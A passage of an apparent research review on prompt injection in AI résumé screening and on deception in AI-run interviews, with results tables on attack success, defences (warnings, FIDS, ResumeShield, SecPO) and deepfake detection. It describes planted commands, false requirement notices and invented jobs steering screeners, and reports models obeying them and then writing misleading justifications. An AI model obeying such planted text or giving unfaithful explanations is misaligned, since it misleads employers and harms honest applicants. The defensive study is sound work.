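| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 16.2 | 21.3 | 8.5 | 74.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 11.9 | 28.7 | 7.3 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 38.1 |
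| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6 | 99.6 | 82.4 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.9 | 38.0 | 18.5 | 52.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0 | 28.9 | 13.5 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6 | 40.0 | 6.6 | 97.5 |

False notices about the requirements worked best in nine of the twelve rows, and keywords worked worst in ten. With GPT-4o Mini, the figures were 97.5% for false notices and 6.6% for keywords. In a separate test without planted text, Qwen3 8B with reasoning off already gave 19% of candidates the top label, so 81% could move up. The notices seem to have raised almost all of them.

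Mu and colleagues conclude that changing the apparent requirements is the most dangerous approach. But the text about relaxed requirements is also many times longer than the one-sentence command, repeats its message in several forms, and includes commands to give the top label. It may have succeeded as much because of its length and repetition as because it changed the requirements. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to test texts of equal length, each with only one kind of content.

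The invented job works like an ordinary lie on a résumé. A model that accepts it in hidden text would probably accept it in visible text too, though Mu and colleagues did not test this.

The paper also says that text at the end of the résumé was consistently the most effective, but this was true in only four of the twelve rows of its results. Text in fields such as the candidate's name or location did best in six.

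Hidden lists of skills, the most common trick in real résumés, resemble the keywords tested here, which were the least effective type of hidden text. Except in the two rows for GPT-5 models at minimal reasoning, keywords raised the labels of 7% to 23% of candidates. Some of those candidates might have received a higher label without them.

### How much of the change came from the text

Mu and colleagues ran their language models at the default settings, which usually allow some randomness, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Some labels would therefore have risen on a second reading even if nobody had changed the résumé. The usual control is to run each unaltered résumé twice and count how many labels rise by chance, but Mu and colleagues don't describe doing this.

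Their models certainly disagreed with each other. Three of them labelled the same 463 unaltered pairs and reached full agreement on only 96, or 20.7%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among three or more raters, was 0.079. It is calculated as:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Much of the disagreement came from differences in how strict the models were. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B accepted 80.3% of candidates as a potential or strong match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9%. Two models can differ this much even if each gives the same answers every time, so the low kappa can't replace the missing control. But it suggests many candidates are borderline cases whose labels could easily change on a second run.

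The weakest text in each row gives a rough upper limit on how many labels rose by chance. Keywords raised only 6.6% of labels with GPT-4o Mini, so chance probably raised no more than about that many, unless the keywords also lowered some labels. Chance therefore can't explain why relaxed requirements raised 97.5% of the same model's labels, or why the invented job raised 40%. It could explain most of the keywords' success with several models.

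Baxi and colleagues' equal pools are less vulnerable to this problem because, if a model merely shuffled the candidates at random, their gains and losses would cancel out.

The rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini at minimal reasoning are harder to interpret. They exceed 82% for all four types of hidden text, and even a list of keywords raised 93.7% of labels with GPT-5 Mini. Mu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5, which rewards safe and helpful answers rather than simple refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Mini's rate for keywords falls to 9.1% with high reasoning. Four very different texts produced almost the same result, so the models may be reacting to the presence of any extra text, or there may be a problem with the labels they gave the unaltered résumés. Testing neutral filler of the same length would help to distinguish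 these possibilities. Until then, the GPT-5 rates are weak evidence about planted commands.

Mu and colleagues also tested whether planted text could get models to accept candidates whom no recruiter would want. Three people with experience of hiring for software and machine learning jobs labelled 61 pairs. Their agreement was not much higher than the models' (kappa 0.122), but they unanimously rejected 19 of the candidates. Planted text raised the models' average acceptance rate for these 19 from 5.3% to 42.2%.

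That is a large effect, close to the average success rate of about 41% across the whole table. A candidate's clear unsuitability apparently gave the models little protection against planted text. The estimate of this effect rests on only 19 pairs, though, and includes the two GPT-5 rows. If those models behaved as they did elsewhere, the average for the other models was about 32%.

### Whether reasoning protects a screener

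Reasoning should plausibly help a model resist planted text, since working through a résumé step by step gives it more chance to notice a command that doesn't belong there. Mu and colleagues' results mostly support this. Averaged over the four types of text, the text's success rate fell from 94.8% to 21.1% when GPT-5 Mini reasoned at length, and from 45.6% to 34.5% when Qwen3 8B reasoned. For GPT-OSS-120B, more reasoning lowered it only from 30.0% to 28.5%.

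The comparisons have weaknesses. GPT-5 Mini improves by far the most, but that depends on its puzzling rates at minimal reasoning. For Qwen3 8B with reasoning off, the success rates are all rounded multiples of 1.25%, as they would be if the test used 20 pairs instead of 150. Mu and colleagues also say that all models shared one prompt, but elsewhere they describe "advanced" prompting for the high settings of GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS-120B and simpler prompting for the low ones. If the prompts differed, they may explain some of the improvement attributed to reasoning.

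The table also has exceptions. More reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B more likely to credit the invented job, raising the rate from 21.3% to 28.7%. This may be because reasoning leads a model to read the résumé more carefully, and the invented job looks like real evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on all four types. The two models also differ in other training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

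*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) argues that reasoning can make a successful attack harder to notice. Wirth compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, one standard and one trained to reason. Each read three invented CVs for a data scientist job, chose one candidate and wrote a persuasive letter recommending them to the head of HR. The best candidate had a doctorate in computational linguistics. The worst, Jonas Becker, had a business degree, basic SQL and part-time experience as a supermarket cashier.

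Without hidden text, both versions chose the candidate with the doctorate. When Becker's CV contained a hidden command to select him, both chose Becker, so reasoning did not prevent the manipulation in this case.

The letters differed. The standard version credited Becker with Python experience that his CV did not mention, a claim a recruiter could check. The reasoning version's working notes contained a plan to make him look good and the others look bad, and its letter argued that he would fit in best as a native German speaker. Wirth considers this argument more dangerous because it relies on judgment instead of invented skills. But the CVs undermine it too, since the candidate with the doctorate speaks fluent German and already lives in Mannheim, while Becker lives in Cologne. Wirth did not show the letters to recruiters, so the claim that the second one is more convincing is his own assessment.

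In a further test, the planted text also included instructions for presenting Becker's weaknesses as strengths, including his mediocre degree grade. The model's standard version left the grade out of the letter. The reasoning version presented it as a strength, but also wrote in the letter that it had "reframed" his basic SQL as a strength. That gave the manipulation away, making it easier to catch than with the simpler command.

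Wirth presents one letter for each version and condition, and notes that another run might not repeat the same errors. His study can show that a reasoning model sometimes obeys a planted command and then defends its choice, but not how often this happens or whether standard models do it less.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Mu and colleagues measured how often planted text changes the verdict of models that return only a label, while Wirth examined what a model writes after the text has changed its choice. Reasoning could make successful attacks rarer but the remaining ones more persuasive, although there is little evidence for the second effect.

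There is better evidence that a manipulated screener gives misleading reasons. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which an applicant's planted text or an employee's unauthorised request was meant to reverse a model's decision. The decision changed in 93 cases, and the model's explanation had a new fault in all of them. When the decision stayed the same, a new fault appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. In one example, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" for an identical résumé and gave a new reason to support the change. A recruiter who reads the explanation without opening the résumé may therefore find nothing wrong.

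### Results from newer models

Many of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Roy and colleagues' November 2026 study includes three newer models, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, along with the older GPT-OSS-120B. All four are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

The planted text was a demand for a favourable result, a claim that the employer had approved an exception, or a request to accept weaker evidence for the required qualifications. Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied, so newer models are not automatically safe. Roy and colleagues report a rate of about 96% for unprotected screening and below 6% with the most effective controls.

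The leading closed models may resist hidden text better, but none of these hiring experiments tested one released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from a grading study by Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), who ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded documents containing hidden instructions. Most frontier models barely changed their grades. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception when wordy instructions appeared at the beginning or in the middle of longer papers. GPT-4o mini, which Baxi and colleagues and Mu and colleagues both used, inflated its grades by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

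In both grading and résumé screening, a model judges a document whose author wants a high score. If the grading result carries over, simple planted commands will fail against most frontier models, and experiments on GPT-4o mini overstate the danger to employers who use frontier models. False experience could still work. The models' output in the grading study almost never mentioned the injections, even when the models resisted them, so an employer using such a model would rarely learn which applicants had tried one.

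## Tests of defences against manipulated résumés

Employers can try to protect a screener by adding a warning about manipulation to the model's prompt, training the model to detect instructions that don't belong, or cleaning the résumé and keeping its text separate from the employer's instructions. In published tests, warnings and training made planted text less effective but also made the screener reject many honest applicants. The evidence for cleaning and separation in hiring comes mainly from a simulation, though researchers have tested similar methods with real models on other tasks.

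### Warning the model and training it

Mu and colleagues tested a warning and a trained defence against the four types of planted text from their attack experiments. The warning was one sentence in the employer's instructions that told the model to label any candidate who tries to cheat as no match, rather than to ignore the planted text and judge the rest of the résumé.

The trained defence is called FIDS, for Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation. The researchers took 10,000 examples from UltraChat, a general collection of AI conversations, and inserted into each an unrelated instruction from another example. They trained the model to point out the inserted instruction instead of following it. These instructions were harmless, so the model could not rely on malicious wording and had to learn which text was out of place. The training data included no résumés.

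The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over four positions in the résumé.

| Planted text | No defence | Warning | FIDS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 30.6 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 9.1 |
| Invented job | 41.1 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| Keywords | 16.3 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| Relaxed requirements | 80.9 | 80.7 | 54.6 | 41.1 |
| Average | 42.2 | 32.1 | 26.8 | 16.0 |

The warning had almost no effect on false notices that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. The percentages are consistent with 1,852 attempts (463 candidates and four positions), in which case the warning prevented a net total of four. The model may not connect these notices with cheating by the candidate because they appear to come from the employer.

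This result seems to come from a single small model, Qwen3 8B with reasoning off, whose acceptance rate elsewhere in the paper matches the one in these tests. The same warning helped other models more, cutting the success rate of the false notices from 97.5% to 44.2% with GPT-4o Mini and from 50.8% to 20.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all twelve model settings, the average success rate fell from 67% to 50%.

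FIDS was more effective than the warning on average, as Mu and colleagues report, but the warning did better against invented jobs and keywords. FIDS trains a model to find instructions, which neither of these needs to contain. This matters because most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés gives no command.

### What these defences cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues also ran the defended screener on résumés without planted text. Without a defence, it accepted 46.2% of candidates as a potential or strong match. That fell to 33.7% with the warning, 35.9% with FIDS and 26.8% with both. For 1,000 honest applicants, the numbers are:

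| Defence | Accepted | Accepted before, now lost | Share of those accepted before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | – | – |
| Warning | 337 | 125 | 27% |
| FIDS | 359 | 103 | 22% |
| Both | 268 | 194 | 42% |

The paper gives the warning a "utility score" of 87.5%, which is 100 minus the 12.5-point fall in acceptance. This makes the warning's effect on applicants look smaller, because the score is based on everyone who applied, including the 538 whom the screener would have rejected anyway. Of the applicants good enough to pass the undefended screener, about one in four fail because of the warning, and about two in five fail because of both defences together.

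Some of these rejections may have been correct. Nobody established which candidates deserved to pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much stricter with the same group even without a defence, so Qwen3 8B may have been too lenient. But none of these applicants had manipulated their résumés, so a defence that responded only to manipulation would not have changed their labels.

If a defence makes a screener stricter with everyone, an employer that interviews a fixed number of people could compensate by lowering its threshold, as Mu and colleagues recommend. Lowering the threshold would not help if the defence lowers some candidates' labels arbitrarily. The extra strictness also makes the attack results harder to interpret, because a screener that rejected everyone would have an attack success rate of zero.

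Because few applicants hide text, the defences would exclude far more honest applicants than they would stop manipulations. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants hide text, in line with hireEZ's data, and that the four types of text are equally common. About 4.2 of the 10 would get a better label without a defence, compared with 1.6 with both defences. The employer would prevent between two and three manipulations and lose about 192 honest applicants whom it would otherwise have accepted, or roughly 70 for each manipulation prevented. The true benefit is probably smaller, since most real hidden text resembles the keywords. On these figures, an employer would do better with no defence than with either of these.

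### Cleaning the résumé and fencing it off

Barach's ResumeShield changes the material that reaches the model, so it needs no training. It works in four stages:

1. It drops any text that the page would not display.
2. It removes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones.
3. It blanks out phrases that match a list of known commands.
4. It puts what remains between reserved markers, and the employer's instructions tell the model never to obey anything between them.

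The first three stages are filters. The fourth, which Barach calls the fence, is a form of channel separation. It uses markers to keep the candidate's text apart from the employer's instructions, so that the model treats that text only as material to be judged. ResumeShield also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant can't end the fenced section early and place text outside it.

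Barach tested the system on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained planted commands. He then ran an ablation, switching off parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

| Active stages | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 72 of 72 (100%) |
| Blanking out known phrases only | 44 of 72 (61.1%) |
| Dropping undisplayed text only | 24 of 72 (33.3%) |
| All three filters | 12 of 72 (16.7%) |
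| Fence only | 0 of 72 |
| Filters and fence | 0 of 72 |

Barach concludes that separation is enough on its own and that filters are a useful addition. But the zero result follows from how he programmed his simulated screener, which obeyed commands outside the fence and ignored those inside it.

He acknowledges that a real model would respect the fence only partly, and asks readers to rely instead on the ranking, which puts separation above filtering. But the same rule also produces much of that ranking, since no filter can leave fewer than zero attacks effective. If a real model obeyed 30% of fenced commands, the fence alone would do worse than the filters, which leave 16.7% of attacks effective. Using both would leave about 5%, provided that they fail independently. This is a good reason to combine the two defences, but the experiment cannot show which is stronger.

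The 16.7% also depends on the test's design. Barach placed commands in nine ways, with eight résumés for each, half in familiar wording and half reworded to avoid the phrase list. Six of the nine ways rely on text that the page doesn't display, so the first stage removes all 48 of those commands. That leaves 24, and the results are consistent with the filters catching all 12 with familiar wording and none of the 12 reworded ones. If every applicant had reworded the command, the same filters would have left a third of attacks effective.

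### The concealment dilemma

ResumeShield also includes a detector for suspicious files, which caught 68 of the 72 altered résumés. The four it missed all had reworded commands in plain view. Barach infers that applicants face a "concealment dilemma". Software can detect that a command is hidden, regardless of its wording. A visible, reworded command may get past the software, but a recruiter who opens the file will see that the applicant tried to instruct the AI.

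The argument is sensible, but four missed files are weak evidence for it, and it depends on several conditions. One is that the software recognises every way of hiding text. Barach's detector covered all the hiding methods in his test because he wrote both the detector and the attacks. It does not yet read PDFs or word-processor files, the usual formats for résumés, and he notes that these offer more places to hide text.

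A visible command in a résumé may carry little risk for the applicant where recruiters see only a score and a short summary, because a recruiter has to read the résumé itself to notice the command.

The dilemma also applies only to text that looks suspicious to a person. Baxi and colleagues tested a sentence of praise that worked well on DeepSeek-V3.2, and a recruiter would probably take it for ordinary self-promotion. Applicants who use praise or false claims can therefore leave them in plain view.

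### How well separation works in real models

Tests on real models show that separation helps, but how well it works depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. A fixed attack uses the same text whatever the defence, while an adaptive attacker sees how the defended system responds and revises the text until it works.

Defences that only add text to the prompt do badly against adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested one that puts special markers around parts of the prompt, much as ResumeShield does, and another that repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

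*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Averaged over several defences on a small Qwen model, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and adaptive ones 41.8%. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 from a vulnerable subset, so the choice of cases may explain some of the difference.

Developers can also train a model to respect the separation. They give untrusted text its own message type, which the text can't change, and train the model to ignore any instructions in that text. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence of this kind, was trained on simple, fixed attacks. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead made up to 240 attempts to find a strong attack on each training example, then trained the model on the best one.

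They also changed the target of the training. Meta-SecAlign's method keeps the model close to the original model's behaviour on text with an injection, which is the behaviour that needs to change. SecPO aims for this:

new model's answers to the text with the injection = original model's answers to the same text without it

For a résumé screener, this would mean giving the same score with and without the planted text. Chen and colleagues tested both defences on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.6 27B. The first two rows of the table give the range across both models, and the other rows cover only Qwen3.6 27B.

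| Test | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks on general tasks | 1.8–2.9% | 1.4–1.8% |
| Adaptive attacks on the same tasks | 84.6–95.1% | 1.8–13.3% |
| Agent tasks, up to 800 attempts each | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Agent tasks with an injection close to the assigned task | 55.1% | 12.3% |

The last row is the most relevant to hiring. In one of its 481 cases, the model must diagnose a patient, and the injected text is meant to make it give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A command in a résumé is likewise meant to change the model's answer to the employer's question. In the wider set of 1,838 agent cases, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against the SecPO model, 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.6. The models ran in different agent software, so the comparison is rough.

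SecPO did not noticeably reduce the models' abilities. The larger model's average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. But none of those tests involved borderline job applicants, so an employer would still need to check how the model treats unaltered résumés, as Mu and colleagues did.

Most applicants resemble the fixed attacker more than the adaptive one, who could try hundreds of times in these tests. But someone with access to the same model could run the search and share the result. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers on the hireEZ study, told Kingery that free templates and online videos already help people plant hidden prompts. SecPO raised the average cost of a successful attack from about $6 to $35, which one person can still afford and is trivial for someone who sells templates. A text tuned to one résumé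 and one job may work less well on others, but nobody has tested this in hiring.

Chen and colleagues do not consider prompt injection solved. The attacks that still succeeded often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. They expect attackers will also supply misleading information that contains no instructions but leads the model to the wrong conclusion.

### Why a plausible lie gets through

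Applicants can already deceive a hiring system by lying about their experience. Suppose two people submit identical résumés that openly claim five years in hospital billing, and only one is telling the truth. A defence that checks only the text can't reject the liar without also rejecting the honest applicant.

Software can catch careless lies, such as a claim to have used a program before it was released. Channel separation doesn't help with more careful lies, which only evidence from outside the résumé can expose.

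In Mu and colleagues' tests, both defences together cut the success rate of invented jobs from 41.1% to 7.0%. However, the model received those jobs along with the code that concealed them and labels describing them as hidden. The same job in an ordinary work history would give the model no such clues, so the result may not apply there.

### What to do with a flagged résumé

The detector that Augey and colleagues built at Indeed uses a small trained model to pick out suspicious résumés and a larger one to check them. Its most precise version caught 165 of 168 real résumés with commands and wrongly flagged 3 of 1,777 without, so 98% of its flags were correct. That percentage would be lower if fewer of the résumés contained commands, and even an accurate detector can produce mostly false flags when few résumés contain what it looks for.

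Commands are much rarer in ordinary use than in that test. Indeed estimates that at least 0.01% of résumés contain them, or 100 in a million. At that rate, the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 1,700 honest applicants, or about 17 for each real case. At a rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag fewer than two for each real case. The estimates of wrong flags rest on only three false alarms. They may also be too high, because Indeed drew the test résumés from a system that monitors for suspicious files, so the honest ones may have been unusually hard to classify.

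An employer that automatically rejected flagged applicants could therefore turn away more honest people than manipulators. At two minutes each, a person could check the 1,800 résumés flagged per million applications in only 60 hours.

Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person, with the evidence attached, instead of rejecting them. Employment lawyers give similar advice. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) tells employers not to let AI reject applicants on its own, and Mintz calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard. Mintz adds that some applicant tracking systems strip formatting, which can make hidden text visible to the reviewer.

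With Mu and colleagues' warning, recruiters cannot separately review applicants rejected for suspected cheating. The prompt tells the model to reject cheats and return only a label, so a recruiter cannot tell whether an applicant was rejected for cheating or for lacking the skills. Honest applicants rejected because of this defence are therefore never flagged for a recruiter to check.

False flags are also unlikely to affect all applicants equally. Barach points out that unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates available to an applicant, so some groups may trigger a detector more often. In his own test, the detector flagged none of the 32 clean résumés, but a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 9%. Even a correct flag can be unfair if a recruiter or a template added the flagged text without the applicant's knowledge.

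An employer can avoid many of the problems hidden text causes by removing it and scoring only what a reader would see. ResumeShield does this before the model reads the résumé, and in Barach's simulation an altered résumé then received the same score as the original. The hidden text doesn't help a manipulator or hurt an applicant whose badly made template included it by accident, and the employer can score the application without first deciding what anyone intended. Mu and colleagues recommend keeping the original file as well as the cleaned text, so that a recruiter can compare them later and ask the applicant about any difference.

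## Trials and experiments on interview bots and deepfake candidates

An interview can expose a false claim that no text filter would catch, because the applicant has to answer questions about it. Researchers have good evidence that interview bots work well with ordinary applicants, but much less evidence on how well the bots work when applicants get their answers from another AI, send a stand-in, alter their face or voice, or try to persuade the bot to give them a better score.

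### The largest trial of an interview bot

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

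The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Speech recognition turned the applicant's words into text, a language model wrote the next question, and a speech system read it aloud. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

Applicants received offers in 9.73% of cases with the AI interviewer and 8.70% with a human one, a relative increase of 12%. The share who started the job was also higher with the AI (6.62% versus 5.63%), as was the share still employed a month later (5.42% versus 4.62%). This is probably because the AI collected more information. Half of its interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. However, 5% of applicants refused to continue with the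 AI, and it broke down in 7% of interviews.

These results don't show whether the bot resists deception, because nobody tested it with deceptive applicants and none of the main outcomes would reveal one. An impostor who got the job and stayed for a month would count as a success. Jabarian and Henkel's preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), includes no planned outcomes about deception or identity. They do warn that applicants may try to game a voice agent by repeating buzzwords or reading from a script.

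Undetected deception could also produce an effect of this size. An increase of 1.03 percentage points among 40,103 applications is about 413 extra offers, and a bot that helped one applicant in a hundred bluff their way to an offer would produce nearly the same increase. Later results make this unlikely to be the main explanation. Failing a background check can stop a hire from starting, but among people who accepted an offer, 73% started work after an AI interview, compared with 69% after a human one. In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. However, a skilled person using a false name could also start work and be productive.

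Fortune suggested that AI interviews could solve "career catfishing", in which people accept a job and never turn up. The claim is therefore not about false identities.

The trial probably attracted few determined deceivers, because the jobs paid roughly $280 to $435 a month and a quarter of the candidates applied in person at a recruitment centre. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cautions that the trial covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

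Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter. Some may have expected the AI to be easier. If dishonest applicants expect the same, offering the choice lets them pick the interviewer they think they can fool.

### Answers supplied by another AI

In a remote interview, a candidate can read out answers written by AI. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) drew on 167 Reddit comments about getting through AI interviews and on interviews with job seekers. Some people described using chatbots to write polished answers, or AI voices to deliver them. One reason they gave was frustration with the format, including limits on re-recording. The study can't show how often these methods work.

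There appears to be no controlled study from 2025 or 2026 in which interviewers or bots had to distinguish candidates with live AI help from those without it. Inquirer's *Study shows pitfalls of using AI to cheat in job interview exams* describes an older test, which found that ChatGPT's answers could fool interviewers in coding interviews. Interviewing.io, which sells interview practice, ran the test.

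Companies that sell interview software have published differing findings on how common cheating is. An analysis by the interview platform Fabric, published by SHRM, found signs of cheating in 38.5% of nearly 20,000 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026. Hirevue's *Do Cheaters Prosper?* (2025) concludes that only a small minority of candidates cheat.

Fabric's 38.5% is a share of candidates flagged, which depends on the detector's errors as well as on the candidates:

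share flagged = c × s + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of candidates who cheat, s is the share of cheats the detector catches, and f is the share of honest candidates it wrongly flags. If the detector catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest candidates, 39% of candidates cheat. If it wrongly flags 20% instead, 26% cheat. Without an error rate, the figure is consistent with either share, and even with Hirevue's small minority.

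The closest controlled evidence on interview bots comes from typed surveys. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors readily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance when an AI agent adopted a consistent persona and completed the whole survey. The agents still left traces in their behaviour, and combining several of these improved detection considerably. An interviewer has more evidence, such as pauses and answers to follow-up questions, but candidates can put an AI's answer into their own words, which would remove many of the clues in the text.

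### Altered faces on live video

The most relevant experiment on altered faces is small. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded 108 live identity checks with six volunteers, who appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and with another person's face in 72. The identity-check system analysed the video and asked the volunteers to perform short, randomly chosen actions. It judged 94.4% of the sessions correctly, accepting two of the 72 with altered faces (2.8%) and rejecting four of the 36 with genuine ones (11.1%).

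The 11.1% false rejection rate comes from four errors in 36 sessions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The uncertainty is even greater because only six people took part. Firc and colleagues also excluded sessions in which the person ran out of time, without counting them, so the 11.1% omits honest candidates who would fail a real check because they were too slow.

Asking people to perform actions seemed to make fakes easier to detect. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine video, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 while they performed the actions.

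Even the lower figure is surprisingly good, because the same detection method averaged only 0.579 across 21 ways of making deepfakes in *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a large collection of test videos. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since *Celeb-DF++* scores single frames and Firc and colleagues averaged over many. Firc and colleagues' altered videos also went through extra processing that the genuine ones did not, so the detector may have detected traces of that processing as well as flaws in the face. An employer shouldn't expect 94% accuracy from the same system with other candidates and equipment.

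*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) tested a deepfake detector that uses where each person in a two-person video call is looking. It was right 82.5% of the time on the researchers' own recordings. They warn that it could mistake people with a squint, or with social differences that affect eye contact, for deepfakes.

### How far detectors fall on new material

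Detectors usually do much worse on fakes unlike the ones in their training data. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors, all trained on an older collection, on new clips from seven recent video generators. The detectors had AUCs between 0.756 and 0.943 on *Celeb-DF++*, but only between 0.440 and 0.697 on the new clips. The detector that did best on *Celeb-DF++* fell from 0.943 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

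This drop probably overstates the problem for interviews. The detectors were trained to spot edits to real faces, but the new clips were entirely AI-generated, so they differed from the training data in type as well as age. A candidate on a live call may be altering a real face, which is closer to what the detectors were trained on.

Commercial detectors also have trouble outside the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024.

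### How well people do

People who watched the *DF26* clips identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos. They could tell the two apart to some extent, though not well enough to be relied on. Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% near chance, which is too pessimistic because the viewers called 24% of the real videos fake. If they had been guessing, they would have called about 24% of the fakes fake too.

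*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) found somewhat better results with 195 participants, who correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were equally confident about both, despite making more mistakes on the deepfakes, so an interviewer's certainty doesn't reliably show whether a candidate is genuine. Fake photographs seem to be harder to detect than fake videos. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine earlier studies of fake face images, and in several of them untrained people did little better than chance on the best fakes.

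The table applies these error rates to 1,000 candidates, assuming for illustration that 10 use an altered face.

| Who judges | Fakes caught, of 10 | Genuine candidates wrongly flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers in *DF26* | 5.3 | 238 | 2% |
| Viewers in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 7.2 | 208 | 3% |
| The live system of Firc and colleagues | 9.7 | 110 | 8% |

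Even the best of the three would flag about 11 genuine candidates for every fake it caught. As with résumés, a flag justifies a further check but not an automatic rejection.

The viewers in these studies watched recordings and knew that some were fake. No published experiment seems to have measured how well interviewers spot altered faces during live calls. Interviewers have more time than these viewers and can ask the person to do something, but they are also busy listening to the answers. Employers have reported deepfake applicants, but a detection rate can't be calculated from these reports because nobody knows how many applicants went undetected.

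### Altered voices and stand-ins

In a phone interview, a recruiter can't check a bot's face. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time and correctly identified AI voices as artificial about 60% of the time. Recruiters have usually never heard an applicant before the first interview, so the 60% detection rate matters more at that stage. The 80% rate of mistaken identity becomes relevant if an employer tries to confirm by ear that the same person attended two interviews.

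*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a larger study, tested how well 1,768 participants could tell real speech from synthetic speech. Typical accuracy was about 67%, and self-rated computing experts reached 72%. Listeners did worse on real speech than on most kinds of synthetic speech because they had become suspicious of genuine voices. Telling recruiters to listen for fakes may therefore lead them to accuse more honest candidates.

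A deepfake detector should not flag a stand-in who attends an interview with their own face and voice, because the video and audio are real. The employer can catch the substitution only by comparing the interviewee with an identity document or with the person who later starts work. There appear to be no controlled experiments on stand-ins in job interviews.

Some vendor figures cover interview fraud more broadly. Proof, which sells identity verification, writes that the interview company InCruiter found fraud in 25% to 30% of flagged sessions, nearly double the rate human interviewers had found. The figure covers only sessions that had already raised suspicion, and Proof gives no error rate.

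### Speech meant to steer the score

If a language model scores the interview transcript, it receives an applicant's spoken command as text, just as it would a command in a résumé. The applicant could try to change the score afterwards or the interview itself, for example by getting the bot to skip a question. A spoken command is harder to hide than white text on a white page, because anyone who plays the recording can hear it.

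No controlled study seems to have tested spoken commands on interview bots. A published security test of the recruiting platform Jack & Jill included a voice conversation, but a demonstration on one product can't establish a success rate. Grading experiments by Wanjura and colleagues suggest that most frontier models would resist simple commands in a transcript, if the result carries over to interviews.

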